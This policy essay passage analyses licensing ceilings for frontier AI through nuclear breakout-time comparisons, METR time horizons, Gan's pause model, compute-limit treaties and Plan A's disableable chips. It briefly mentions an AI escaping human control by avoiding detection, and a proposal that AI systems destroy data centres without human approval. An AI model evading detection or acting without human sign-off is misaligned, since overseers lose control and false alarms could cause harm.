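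Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-accelerated research. Meeting it triggers the company's own precautions but does not oblige the company to stop. In a public risk report in August, the company acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company expressed more doubt in a confidential version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

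METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Even with full access to its own data, the company had spent months near the threshold without being sure whether it had crossed it.

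### Turning a margin into months

A regulator that wanted a year's breakout time would need to convert a gap in capability into months, and METR's "time horizon" offers a rough way to do so. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. For the best models, it was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

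As an illustration only, suppose that the prohibited threshold is a certain time horizon, that licensed developers may go up to a fixed fraction of it, and that a developer which breaks out keeps to the current trend. The time it needs is

months to threshold = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ ceiling).

The table also shows what happens if the developer progresses twice or half as fast as the trend.

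| Ceiling as a share of the threshold | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 1.8 months | Doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 3.6 months | 1.8 months | 7.2 months |
| A quarter | 7.2 months | 3.6 months | 14.4 months |
| A tenth | 12.0 months | 6.0 months | 23.9 months |
| A hundredth | 23.9 months | 12.0 months | 47.8 months |

A ceiling at half the threshold would leave a margin of less than four months. A 12-month margin requires a ceiling at about a tenth of the threshold. With a ceiling of 27 hours, for example, the threshold would have to be about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Both margins are breakout times, so the warning time would be shorter.

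The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons of individual models were less certain. A systematic error as large as the usual difference in speed between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3. At the current trend, an error that large in a model's horizon would add or remove more than four months of breakout time.

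Fithian (2026) uses data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* to examine whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Difficulty hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Outside that range the relationship is nearly regular, which supports the calculation for the longer tasks a regulator would care about, although nobody has yet tested it near a real threshold.

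A larger difficulty is that task length is only a proxy for danger. METR's tasks are mostly software work that a computer can mark as right or wrong, but a model could also be dangerous because it understands biology or manipulates people. The 50% success rate is also arbitrary. Someone searching for a serious software flaw can try a hundred times and needs to succeed only once, while an AI system trying to escape human control might have to avoid detection every time.

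Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. One extrapolation puts a model's horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, at 26.7 hours on 1 September. Naam finds that this is 133 times the horizon implied by OpenAI's internal data and 177 times the one implied by Google's, which would make the real horizons about 12 and nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecast.

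Naam's comparison depends on converting one kind of benchmark score into another, and it includes little or no data from Anthropic. But OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours also suggests that real research is harder than METR's tests. If Naam is right about the pace, a ceiling at a quarter of the threshold would leave more than 7.2 months.

A secret project might not follow the public trend, which reflects a whole industry that kept buying chips and learning from competitors' products. The project would probably have fewer chips, and it could not openly hire or buy more. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether AI research would keep accelerating if the amount of compute stayed fixed. Better models do more research, which should produce still better models, but the cycle could stall if there were too few chips to run the experiments. Davidson thinks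 the recent doubling in speed rules out a strong version of this objection but not a bottleneck that appears later. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs than a secret project could manage.

On the other hand, a developer that broke out could skip safety testing, stop serving customers, and aim at the one prohibited capability instead of a product that does everything well. It might also start with promising methods that it had been unable to use under the ceiling, and with models that already did much of the research. Progress could therefore be fastest in the first few months of a breakout. A regulator without evidence about which effects would dominate would be wise to plan for the shorter times in the table.

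### How a pause shortens the response time

The calculation assumes that a breakout takes equally long whenever it begins. Gan's model explains why that would be wrong if developers kept installing chips while their models stayed below a ceiling. It concerns two countries, a leader and a follower, and measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. With F for the leader's capability and B for the follower's, the follower progresses at the rate

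dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B).

The first part is the follower's own research. It starts at speed a and grows at rate γ as the country adds chips. The ratio φ(B)/φ(0) represents the help that better models give researchers. The second part is diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader. It closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

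Gan sets these values so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that stops. With these values, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and provides 81% of the follower's initial progress. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower has less to copy as the gap narrows and must make the rest of the progress through its own research.

If both countries agree to pause, their AI models and the gap between them stay the same, so an inspector comparing the models would see no change. But the calculation assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the speed of research every year. The follower catches up in 8.61 months if it starts cheating after one year, and in 5.74 months if it starts after two. The 2015 agreement with Iran capped centrifuges as well as enriched uranium for a similar reason.

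Gan then asks when both countries would willingly keep to the pause. In arbitrary units, each gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a successful breakout, and 1.0 from either an open race or a breakout that the other country catches in time. Inspectors have to catch at least 32% of breakouts in time to make cheating unprofitable, and the less time they have, the more monitoring this takes. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 units it gains by avoiding a race. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the required monitoring reaches that limit when inspectors have 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

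The follower's catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause, after which the countries would no longer find cooperation worthwhile. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would be 3.45 months and cooperation would last at least until month 31.8. Gan's calculation stops there because too little of the proposed 36-month pause would remain for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not cooperate even at the start.

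A 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter a government that weighs gains and losses as Gan assumes, but a government that tries to break out anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Holding the success rate to 10% with a 12-month window would take about six times as much monitoring, which is well over three times the most the countries would pay for.

A national regulator has two advantages over Gan's countries. It does not need the companies' consent, so their willingness to pay for monitoring matters less. It can also punish a company it catches. If a fine and the loss of its licence reduced the company's payoff from 1.0 to zero, in the same units, inspectors would have to catch only 22% of attempts, and the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months.

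### Several developers at the same level

Licensed developers would be closer to equals than to a leader and a follower, since a common ceiling would make those in front stop while the others catch up. Gan considers two countries with the same models and compute. Either would be ahead as soon as it cheated, so if any lead were decisive, monitoring could not deter cheating. An agreement can work only if a lead must be substantial to be decisive, and Gan measures such a lead in months of full-speed progress.

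This version fits a licensing regime well because the required lead can represent the distance from the ceiling to the prohibited threshold. The table shows how breakout time shrinks during a pause, using Gan's original monitoring cost.

| Situation | At the start | After 12 months | After 24 months | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower six months behind, with less compute | 12.0 months | 8.61 months | 5.74 months | Month 18.9 |
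| Follower six months behind, with equal compute and no diffusion | 4.4 months | 2.37 months | 1.22 months | Never possible |
| Equals, breakout needs 6 months of progress | 6.0 months | 3.26 months | 1.71 months | Never possible |
| Equals, breakout needs 12 months of progress | 12.0 months | 7.02 months | 3.86 months | Month 12.4 |
| Equals, breakout needs 18 months of progress | 18.0 months | 11.24 months | 6.52 months | Month 22.8 |

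A ceiling twelve months below the threshold would thus leave only about seven months after one year and less than four after two. To keep the original margin, the regulator would have to lower the ceiling repeatedly or limit the growth of compute. If compute is frozen, the window in Gan's equations stays constant, but real developers might still shorten it by inventing better methods, which have much the same effect as more chips and are harder to count.

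Gan studies only two parties. Five or six licensees would mean more potential cheats to watch, but also more people who could notice one, because engineers move between companies and competitors follow one another's purchases closely.

The exact dates deserve little weight. Gan has no evidence for the value placed on strategic control, and the other national payoffs are also illustrative. The six-month lag and the 12-month chase are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation with the follower would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Cooperation would also end at month 10.9 if the other country needed two months to restart its own programme after an alarm. Doubling the time AI takes to get from 0 to 1 on the capability scale would move the date only from month 18.9 to 19.1.

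Two simplifications matter especially for licensing. Gan's inspectors never raise a false alarm, whereas a real regulator would have to investigate many suspicious training runs that turned out to be innocent. The main example also treats overtaking a paused leader as a victory in itself, but a temporary lead matters only if the cheat can do something irreversible with it. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out all 36 months would still reach the top of the scale first because its research is much faster.

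Gan's more robust conclusion is that a constant capability gap does not guarantee a constant response time. This follows from growth in compute and holds in every version of the model where the response time is above zero to begin with.

### How latent AI capability differs from plutonium

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, the amount it associates with one weapon, is 8 kg. Some critics would cut it to 1 kg, but they still measure plutonium by mass. AI has no agreed equivalent. Benchmarks can show that one model is better than another, but not how much closer it is to causing a catastrophe. Training compute is easier to measure, but as methods improve, the same compute produces a more capable model. A fixed compute limit would therefore allow more capability over time.

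Nuclear inspection depends on accounting for material, a method that would not detect the copying of a model's weights. If someone takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, a careful enough measurement will reveal the loss, but copying weights leaves the original in place. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up about a terabyte, which fits on a drive no bigger than a matchbox. Chips would be easier to account for, since nobody can copy them and running many of them takes a great deal of electricity.

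AI progress also speeds up further progress, because a better model can help design and run the training of its successor. Enriched uranium does not make centrifuges spin faster, although the last steps of enrichment are also short. A ceiling at nine-tenths of the threshold could be dangerously close in both cases, but how quickly an AI developer could close the remaining gap is much harder to calculate in advance.

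An AI developer might cross a prohibited threshold without knowing it, whereas a government cannot reprocess spent fuel by accident. The developer may learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, or months later when someone finds a better way to use it. Anthropic's uncertainty over its own threshold suggests this could realistically happen. Breakout time is normally counted from a decision to break the rules, which a developer that crossed the threshold by accident would not have made. There might also be no unusual purchases or secret meetings for outsiders to detect.

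An AI developer may also have no equivalent of the weapon-making step. Japan has the plutonium but would probably still need a year or two to produce a first usable device. If the prohibited capability is fully automated AI research, the trained model is the finished product, and the developer can run it immediately on the chips that trained it. If the capability is designing a pathogen, someone with a laboratory would still have to make it, and those physical steps would give outsiders another chance to intervene.

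AI chips do not stay useful for as long as plutonium does, which favours the regulator. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so Japan's stock will remain usable for as long as any government needs to plan. AI chips become outdated within several years and need a constant supply of power. A developer that could not buy new chips would gradually lose ground to those that could.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

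Some critics think the comparison leads to the wrong policy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating AI as a nonproliferation problem. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and the cost keeps falling, so they expect restrictions on who may have them to be very hard to enforce. They also worry about concentrating AI in a few companies. They would rather make society resilient, for example by strengthening defences against cyberattacks, than depend on keeping a capability scarce.

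Their objection is strong against any plan to keep a given capability scarce for decades. It is weaker against a ceiling at the frontier, where developers need enormous numbers of chips and commitments as large as Anthropic's $895.4 billion would be hard to hide. But if a capability that costs billions today costs millions in a few years, a licence binding only the largest developers will no longer give warning of who might cross the threshold. Defences would then have to be ready by the time the margin ran out, so a ceiling could provide time to build them but not replace them.

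Gan cites work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. Gan's model leaves this risk out. The risk could be unusually high in AI, because an inspector who examines a developer's training methods learns what its competitors want to know. An inspector can weigh Japan's plutonium without learning anything that would help another country build a bomb.

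METR's work at Anthropic suggests that this obstacle is manageable within one country. The evaluators saw confidential data, published their main conclusions and disclosed that the company had redacted much of the evidence, so the public had to trust them about the rest. Governments might accept such an arrangement from a national regulator, but a rival country would have more reason to doubt that the inspectors would keep secrets and that a conclusion it could not check was correct.

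The comparison can also understate how much an AI developer would lose through restraint. Japan could buy ordinary uranium instead of recycling plutonium and lose little. A developer held well below the threshold might have to give up models that would be very valuable in medicine or engineering. OpenAI argues that automated researchers could help work out how to keep AI systems under human control and build defences against dangerous ones. A low limit on capability would delay some of that work too.

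Supporters of the comparison can accept all these differences, because they mostly borrow a way of reasoning about time, which does not depend on plutonium. Gan takes the idea that verification includes collecting information, judging whether cheating matters, and still having time to respond from an American assessment of the START nuclear arms talks in 1989. A regulator cannot use the nuclear record to set a safe distance from the threshold for AI, and the tools for measuring that distance are much cruder than in the nuclear case. Because the permitted work is highly valuable, developers will also press for a ceiling as close to the threshold as possible.

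## Whether a licence should allow capability close to the threshold

A licence that lets a developer work close to the prohibited threshold is safe only if someone can stop the developer before it crosses. No published proposal shows convincingly how to do that, so for now the ceiling should be well below the threshold. The arguments for a higher ceiling should still be addressed, and a licensing regime could do so under at least five rules.

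| Rule | What a developer may hold | Closest nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Anything below the threshold, if it declares everything | Japan's plutonium |
| Breakout time | Only what would take a set time, such as two years, to turn into something prohibited | The 2015 agreement with Iran |
| Limits on inputs and research | Models trained with less than a set amount of compute | Iran's centrifuge caps and the ban on weapons research |
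| Reversibility | Very capable models, on chips that others can switch off | None that governments have tried |
| Need or joint control | What it can justify, with the most dangerous work in a shared facility | Tests of civil need, and the Acheson–Lilienthal plan |

### Accepting whatever lies below the threshold

Under a disclosure rule, a developer could hold any model below the threshold as long as it told the regulator what it had and admitted inspectors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests what the declarations might contain: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to what its internal risk teams have.

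Disclosure places little burden on developers and preserves nearly all the benefits of advanced AI. It also doesn't require anyone to predict how quickly a permitted model could become dangerous.

A regulator can know exactly what a developer has and still be unable to respond in time. On METR's trend, a developer at half the threshold is 3.6 months from crossing it. Inspectors who reported once a year, as the IAEA does, could find nothing wrong one year and a prohibited model the next.

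Supporters of disclosure could answer that AI developers can report continuously. A regulator with a live view of a company's compute might notice within a day that the company had moved chips from serving customers to training. Early notice helps only if the rules state what happens next. Inspectors had no grounds to object when Japan's domestic plutonium stock grew in 2025. Disclosure is worth having because the other four rules would need the same declarations, but by itself it lets a developer come as close to the threshold as it likes.

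### Setting the ceiling by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 borrows the design of the 2015 agreement with Iran. It would set the ceiling low enough that a skilled, well-resourced team would need at least two to three years to get from permitted AI to gravely dangerous AI. Gravely dangerous AI here means AI that can improve itself without human help or that could help someone carry out a biological attack.

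This rule is attractive because it directly targets the time others have to respond. Better models speed up work on their successors, so progress is fastest just before the danger threshold, and a model that is harmless in itself may be too close to it.

The target is long because any estimate would be poor. If an estimated three years turned out to be one, slow institutions would still have time to act, but an estimated one year might turn out to be four months. The authority could also lower the ceiling. If someone leaked a more efficient training method, it might order developers to destroy the weights of their best permitted model. If someone released a model above the ceiling for anyone to download, it could cut the number of chips each developer may hold.

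The target of 24 to 36 months would be hard to meet. The author thought fully autonomous self-improvement was one to two years away, and that the best downloadable models were six to eight months behind the leaders. Destroying the leaders' weights would add at most eight months, because anyone could start again from the downloadable models. That gives 18 to 32 months in total, so the authority would probably have to restrict chips as well.

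Someone would also have to estimate the breakout time, and the estimate could be very wrong. Suppose time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months from today's 27 hours. If self-improving AI is two years away and the regulator wants a two-year margin, today's best public models would be just acceptable. If it is one year away and the regulator wants three years, the ceiling would fall to models that can handle tasks of about 16 minutes, well below what the best models managed in March 2025. Both cases use figures from the proposal. A project with few chips would progress more slowly, so the ceiling could be higher in both cases.

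Developers know most about their own breakout time, but they gain from long estimates, which justify a higher ceiling. Outside evaluators have less at stake but depend on developers for data. A regulator could ask several teams for a range and use the shortest credible figure. Developers would complain that this lets the most pessimistic team set policy. The best reply is that every ceiling rests on some guess about breakout time, and this rule at least makes the regulator state the guess and revise it.

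Lowering the ceiling would work better for chips than for model weights. Inspectors can watch a company shut down a data centre, but they can't be sure that nobody kept a copy of a model, especially one that cost billions to train.

### Limiting compute and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Its researchers have drafted an international agreement that limits what goes into a model. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that a chip performs. The agreement would treat training runs differently according to size:

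- Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would need neither.

The ban would prohibit training new models on the scale of some that already exist, though people could keep using the existing ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about four times the limit on training compute. Owners would also have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025, in a monitored facility.

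These limits work well against small secret projects, because 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP even at full theoretical speed. They work much less well against open defiance, because 100,000 H100s at half their theoretical speed would pass 10^24 FLOP in under six hours and could do a thousand times as much training in about eight months.

With input limits, inspectors don't have to judge how capable a model is or why someone wants it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a fuller text from the same campaign, presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The American plan of 1946 would likewise have outlawed national plutonium plants, whatever their purpose.

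A limit on compute alone would become weaker every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, which needs no approval, would produce a model as capable as one trained with 10^24 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven.

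The agreement would therefore restrict research into better training methods. The treaty text also covers research into more efficient AI chips and forms of AI that do not rely on machine learning. Inspectors would interview researchers and could monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. It would still restrict scientists severely, and even the much narrower ban on weapons research in Iran was hard to verify.

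Scher and colleagues raise the breakout objection to their own plan. Because the chips would still exist, a country that defied the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it, whereas if governments dismantled the chip industry, rebuilding it might take a decade or more. They reply that strong verification and the political will to enforce the agreement should be enough, and that keeping the chips preserves the benefits of existing models. Political will is the weak point, as it was when Iran openly exceeded its limits.

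The plan has also become dated since November 2025. It was meant to stop development before AI could automate much AI research. Scher and colleagues warned that once such models existed, governments would have to control how people run them as well as how they train new ones. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that such models already exist or soon will.

### Allowing high capability that others can switch off

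Plan A, the scenario in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), would let developers go much further. It is a recommendation to governments, not a forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a blogger who wrote parts of the scenario, the United States and China would take joint control of new AI chips, trace existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres. Each country's auditors would inspect the other's sites. Companies would keep training models there under a ceiling that both governments raised at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, when AI had reached about the level of the most brilliant people, they would pause and spend roughly ten years making it safe.

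Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* lists the duties this would create. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register with the government and accept inspections. Buyers would need permission to resell chips, and developers would have to publish their training methods.

Plan A tolerates so much capability because a rival could take it away. As the research group Forethought describes the plan in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, American data centres would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, each within reach of the other country's forces. The chips would stop unless the rival kept sending them encrypted permission to run. If either government cheated, the other could cut off permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

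This is the only one of the five rules that offers nearly all the benefits of advanced AI together with a quick way to stop a breakout. How well it works depends largely on how many chips a government could hide. The scenario's creators expect to find 98.5% of existing chips, and calculate that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In one branch of the scenario, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, when the world has about 200 million.

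Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. A government could therefore plausibly obtain enough chips for the scenario's secret project. Hiding the chips from auditors inside the country for ten years would be harder than getting them past American export controls.

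The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes AI-driven progress about five times as fast. If that also held for secret projects, one with 1.6 million H100 equivalents might make as much progress in four or five years as one with 500,000 would make in ten.

Forethought uses the same estimate to argue that the lawful chips are the greater danger. Under Plan A, the world's compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If uncontrolled progress to superintelligence would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and a day or less if it collapsed in 2040. Published methods that the regulators had banned would also accumulate, and anyone who left the agreement could use them. Gan's model shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

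The power to disable chips might also start a conflict. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that governments would be tempted to seize or sabotage such exposed data centres first, or to destroy them after a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side has weapons that can survive an attack. Schelling similarly feared that disarmed states might strike one another's nuclear plants.

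Forethought has the opposite worry, that no government would destroy a cheat's data centres when it needed to. The government would lose its own data centres in return, and the cheat might already have copied its weights elsewhere. Forethought suggests that highly reliable AI systems could make the decision without human approval. That would remove the hesitation but make a false alarm much more dangerous.

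Both worries are reasonable, since a government might act too soon in a military crisis and too late when the evidence is unclear. Friedman reports that Plan A itself estimates about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If that risk were constant, it would be about 6% a year, while the consequences of a collapse would grow with every new data centre.

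Forethought leans towards limiting chips first and letting methods improve slowly, because governments can add chips later but would find it very hard to destroy them. But methods leak more easily than chips, and systems that rely on more compute may be easier to oversee because developers can have them reason in text that people can read.

People also disagree about Plan A's openness. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement wanted legal restrictions on sharing AI research because they feared someone would publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware. A project member replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Open research makes a licence easier to enforce, but it also gives every hidden project a better starting point.

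### Requiring a reason, or a shared facility

A regulator could instead make a developer show some benefit before each step towards the ceiling. The developer could not move closer merely because a competitor had. MIRI's treaty text has a version of this rule, under which an international council could, by a two-thirds vote, permit larger training runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

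A stated purpose does not restrict what a general model can do. A model that a company wants for drug discovery might also help someone design a pathogen. Companies will also always be able to state a purpose, as Japan does each year in its plutonium plans.

The regulator could avoid some of this with a stricter test. It could insist on the narrowest system that would do the job, and let permission lapse if the developer did not use the model as declared within a year. Tokyo Electric's unused MOX fuel would have failed such a test. The test would still be weak for the most general models, which companies value for their many uses.

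Some work has to go close to the threshold, such as testing whether a new model can automate AI research. Several developers or governments could do this work in a jointly run facility, so that no single company held the result. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a much larger version, a global AI project. Such a project could spend more on safety than competing companies dare to, but it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and might become powerful relative to the states that created it.

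A smaller facility that only tested models would be easier to set up. Developers would bring their weights and leave with a result. Staff from competing companies might still learn one another's methods, much as A.Q. Khan learned centrifuge technology at Urenco's Dutch contractor. The regulator's own employees should therefore run the tests.

### Benefits, membership and insurance

The simplest argument for a high ceiling is that more capable AI would be more useful. Astral Codex Ten adds that a long delay leaves the world exposed to other dangers that advanced AI might help prevent, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This is a good reason to set the ceiling no lower than safety requires. But a ceiling rules out only the benefits that need a model above it, and people can keep finding new uses for the models below it.

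A strict regime may also struggle to attract members. Many governments accepted the NPT because it left them some nuclear capability, and Finke thinks a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. This is a serious problem for a treaty but a smaller one for a national licence, because companies have to obey the law, although they can lobby against it or move abroad.

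The argument that a high capability ceiling insures against cheating is harder to judge. If licensed developers all stay far below the threshold and someone else crosses it, none of them can quickly catch up. But a high ceiling helps little when the cheat is a licensee, because it lets the cheat get just as close to the threshold as the others. The cheat's lead is then the time the others take to notice, as it would be between two disarmed states that could rebuild their weapons equally fast.

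The argument is much stronger when the threat comes from outside the regime. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, and Scher and colleagues think the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months after an American pause. An American-only ceiling that lasted longer than that would leave American developers with no lead. A country that licenses alone therefore has a reason to set its ceiling higher than an international regime would.

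A high ceiling also brings developers together just below the threshold. Each knows that any of the others could cross within months, so all of them have a reason to prepare. Forethought considers the number of projects able to make very rapid progress a danger separate from the speed of each. The AI Futures Project deliberately accepts this crowding. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox summarise, its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, argues for avoiding a concentration of unprecedented power in a few hands. That trade-off is reasonable if others have time to stop a breakout. If the first developer to cross gains a lasting advantage within weeks, having more competitors mostly increases the chance that one of them will do so.

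### Leaving with the capability intact

A member could also leave the regime lawfully and keep its capability. The NPT does not require a departing state to give up the plants or material it acquired as a member.

Finke considers how a treaty capping AI training compute should end. The treaty would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a party could leave earlier with four months' notice.

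The four-month notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free to respond by the time it finished. If no country outside the treaty could realistically build frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

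This notice period protects a member that fears an outsider, but it gives the remaining members much less protection. On METR's trend, a developer at half the threshold could cross it before the notice expired if it started work on the day its government gave notice. That would break the treaty, but the other members would have less than four months to prove it and respond. If the developer waited until the notice expired, the other members would have 7.6 months. Inspectors would therefore need full access until the last day of the notice period.

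Some treaties require longer notice of withdrawal. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires 12 months, and a state in an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, required two years.

An exit clause could also make a departing member give up what it had gained under the licence, just as Japan might have to return foreign reactor fuel. For AI, this would have to mean chips, because nobody could verify that the member had deleted every copy of its weights. MIRI's treaty text would have the agency assess the risk of a country's withdrawal before approving any transfer of chipmaking equipment to it. The text would also allow members, as a last resort, to take military action against any country working towards superintelligence, whether or not that country belonged to the treaty. A country that left would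 therefore still not be free to cross the threshold, but the treaty would make war a possible response to a lawful withdrawal.

Finke notes that if the limits have a fixed end date, developers who expect them to lapse could spend the final months preparing to race ahead, so regulators might have to restrict those preparations too.

### When the licensee is a company

A company has no right to withdraw from its country's laws. The government can revoke its licence, cut off its electricity, seize its chips and prosecute its managers. A given level of capability is therefore less dangerous in a company's hands than in a state's, as long as the government notices a breakout in time and wants to stop it.

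Friedman points out that the American government can't simply command the AI industry. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls legislation and spending, and courts decide disputes over property and constitutional rights. A company that challenged a closure order might keep its chips running for weeks, which is a large part of a 3.6-month margin. A licence could prevent this by letting the regulator suspend training immediately and having the court hear the challenge afterwards.

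Governments may also be unwilling to act. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips. A government that relied on a developer's models for its economy or armed forces would find it even harder to close the company.

The government might prefer to take the company over. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why Plan A omits this option, citing the Defense Production Act, an American law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. A takeover would give the state the company's weights, chips and staff. Foreign governments would be wise to count a company's latent capability as partly its government's, whatever the licence's terms. Much of Japan's plutonium is also privately owned, which raises the same doubt about whether private ownership keeps a capability from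 the state.

A national licence can thus control companies, but it can't reassure a rival country about the government that issues it. That reassurance would take foreign inspectors, or chips that foreigners can disable, with the risks that Plan A's critics describe.

Companies can also go bankrupt or change owners. If a developer near the threshold failed, its weights might be the most valuable thing its creditors could sell. The licence would have to bar any transfer of the weights to an unlicensed buyer and name someone to guard them in the meantime.

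### Proposals in late 2026

Developers have begun to propose limits themselves. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal's (2026) *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques and human abilities grew. Developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each increase in capability. The proposal resembles Plan A's rising ceiling but lacks the foreign auditors and the power to disable chips.

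OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes basing such limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Each developer would promise not to go below an agreed score until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at METR as saying that perplexity is a better guide than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

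Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own scores. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared measures but argues that this one misses much of what makes models capable and that developers could easily game it. He also argues that it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which the score does not capture.

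Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* provides some evidence for the first drawback. It compared 19 downloadable models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best downloadable models overall. If this result also holds for the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it can be assumed to hold for them.

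That would be a serious flaw in a licensed ceiling. Suppose a regulator capped perplexity at a level 12 months of normal progress below the threshold. Developers progressing at 52% of the usual speed would reach the threshold after about 23 months without exceeding the cap. Ivanov's margin of error gives a range of 16 to 34 months. The regulator would have to tighten the cap repeatedly or limit the later stages of training as well.

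OpenAI's proposal relies on developers to bind themselves. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would also put government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months. On METR's trend, time horizons would double five times in that period, making them 32 times as long, so a ceiling that looked generous when the law passed might be far below what companies' models could already do.

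The government could start limiting growth without knowing exactly where the danger lies, which is an advantage over a fixed ceiling. But capability that grows more slowly would still reach the threshold eventually, so the government would also need the power to stop growth and a rule for deciding when.
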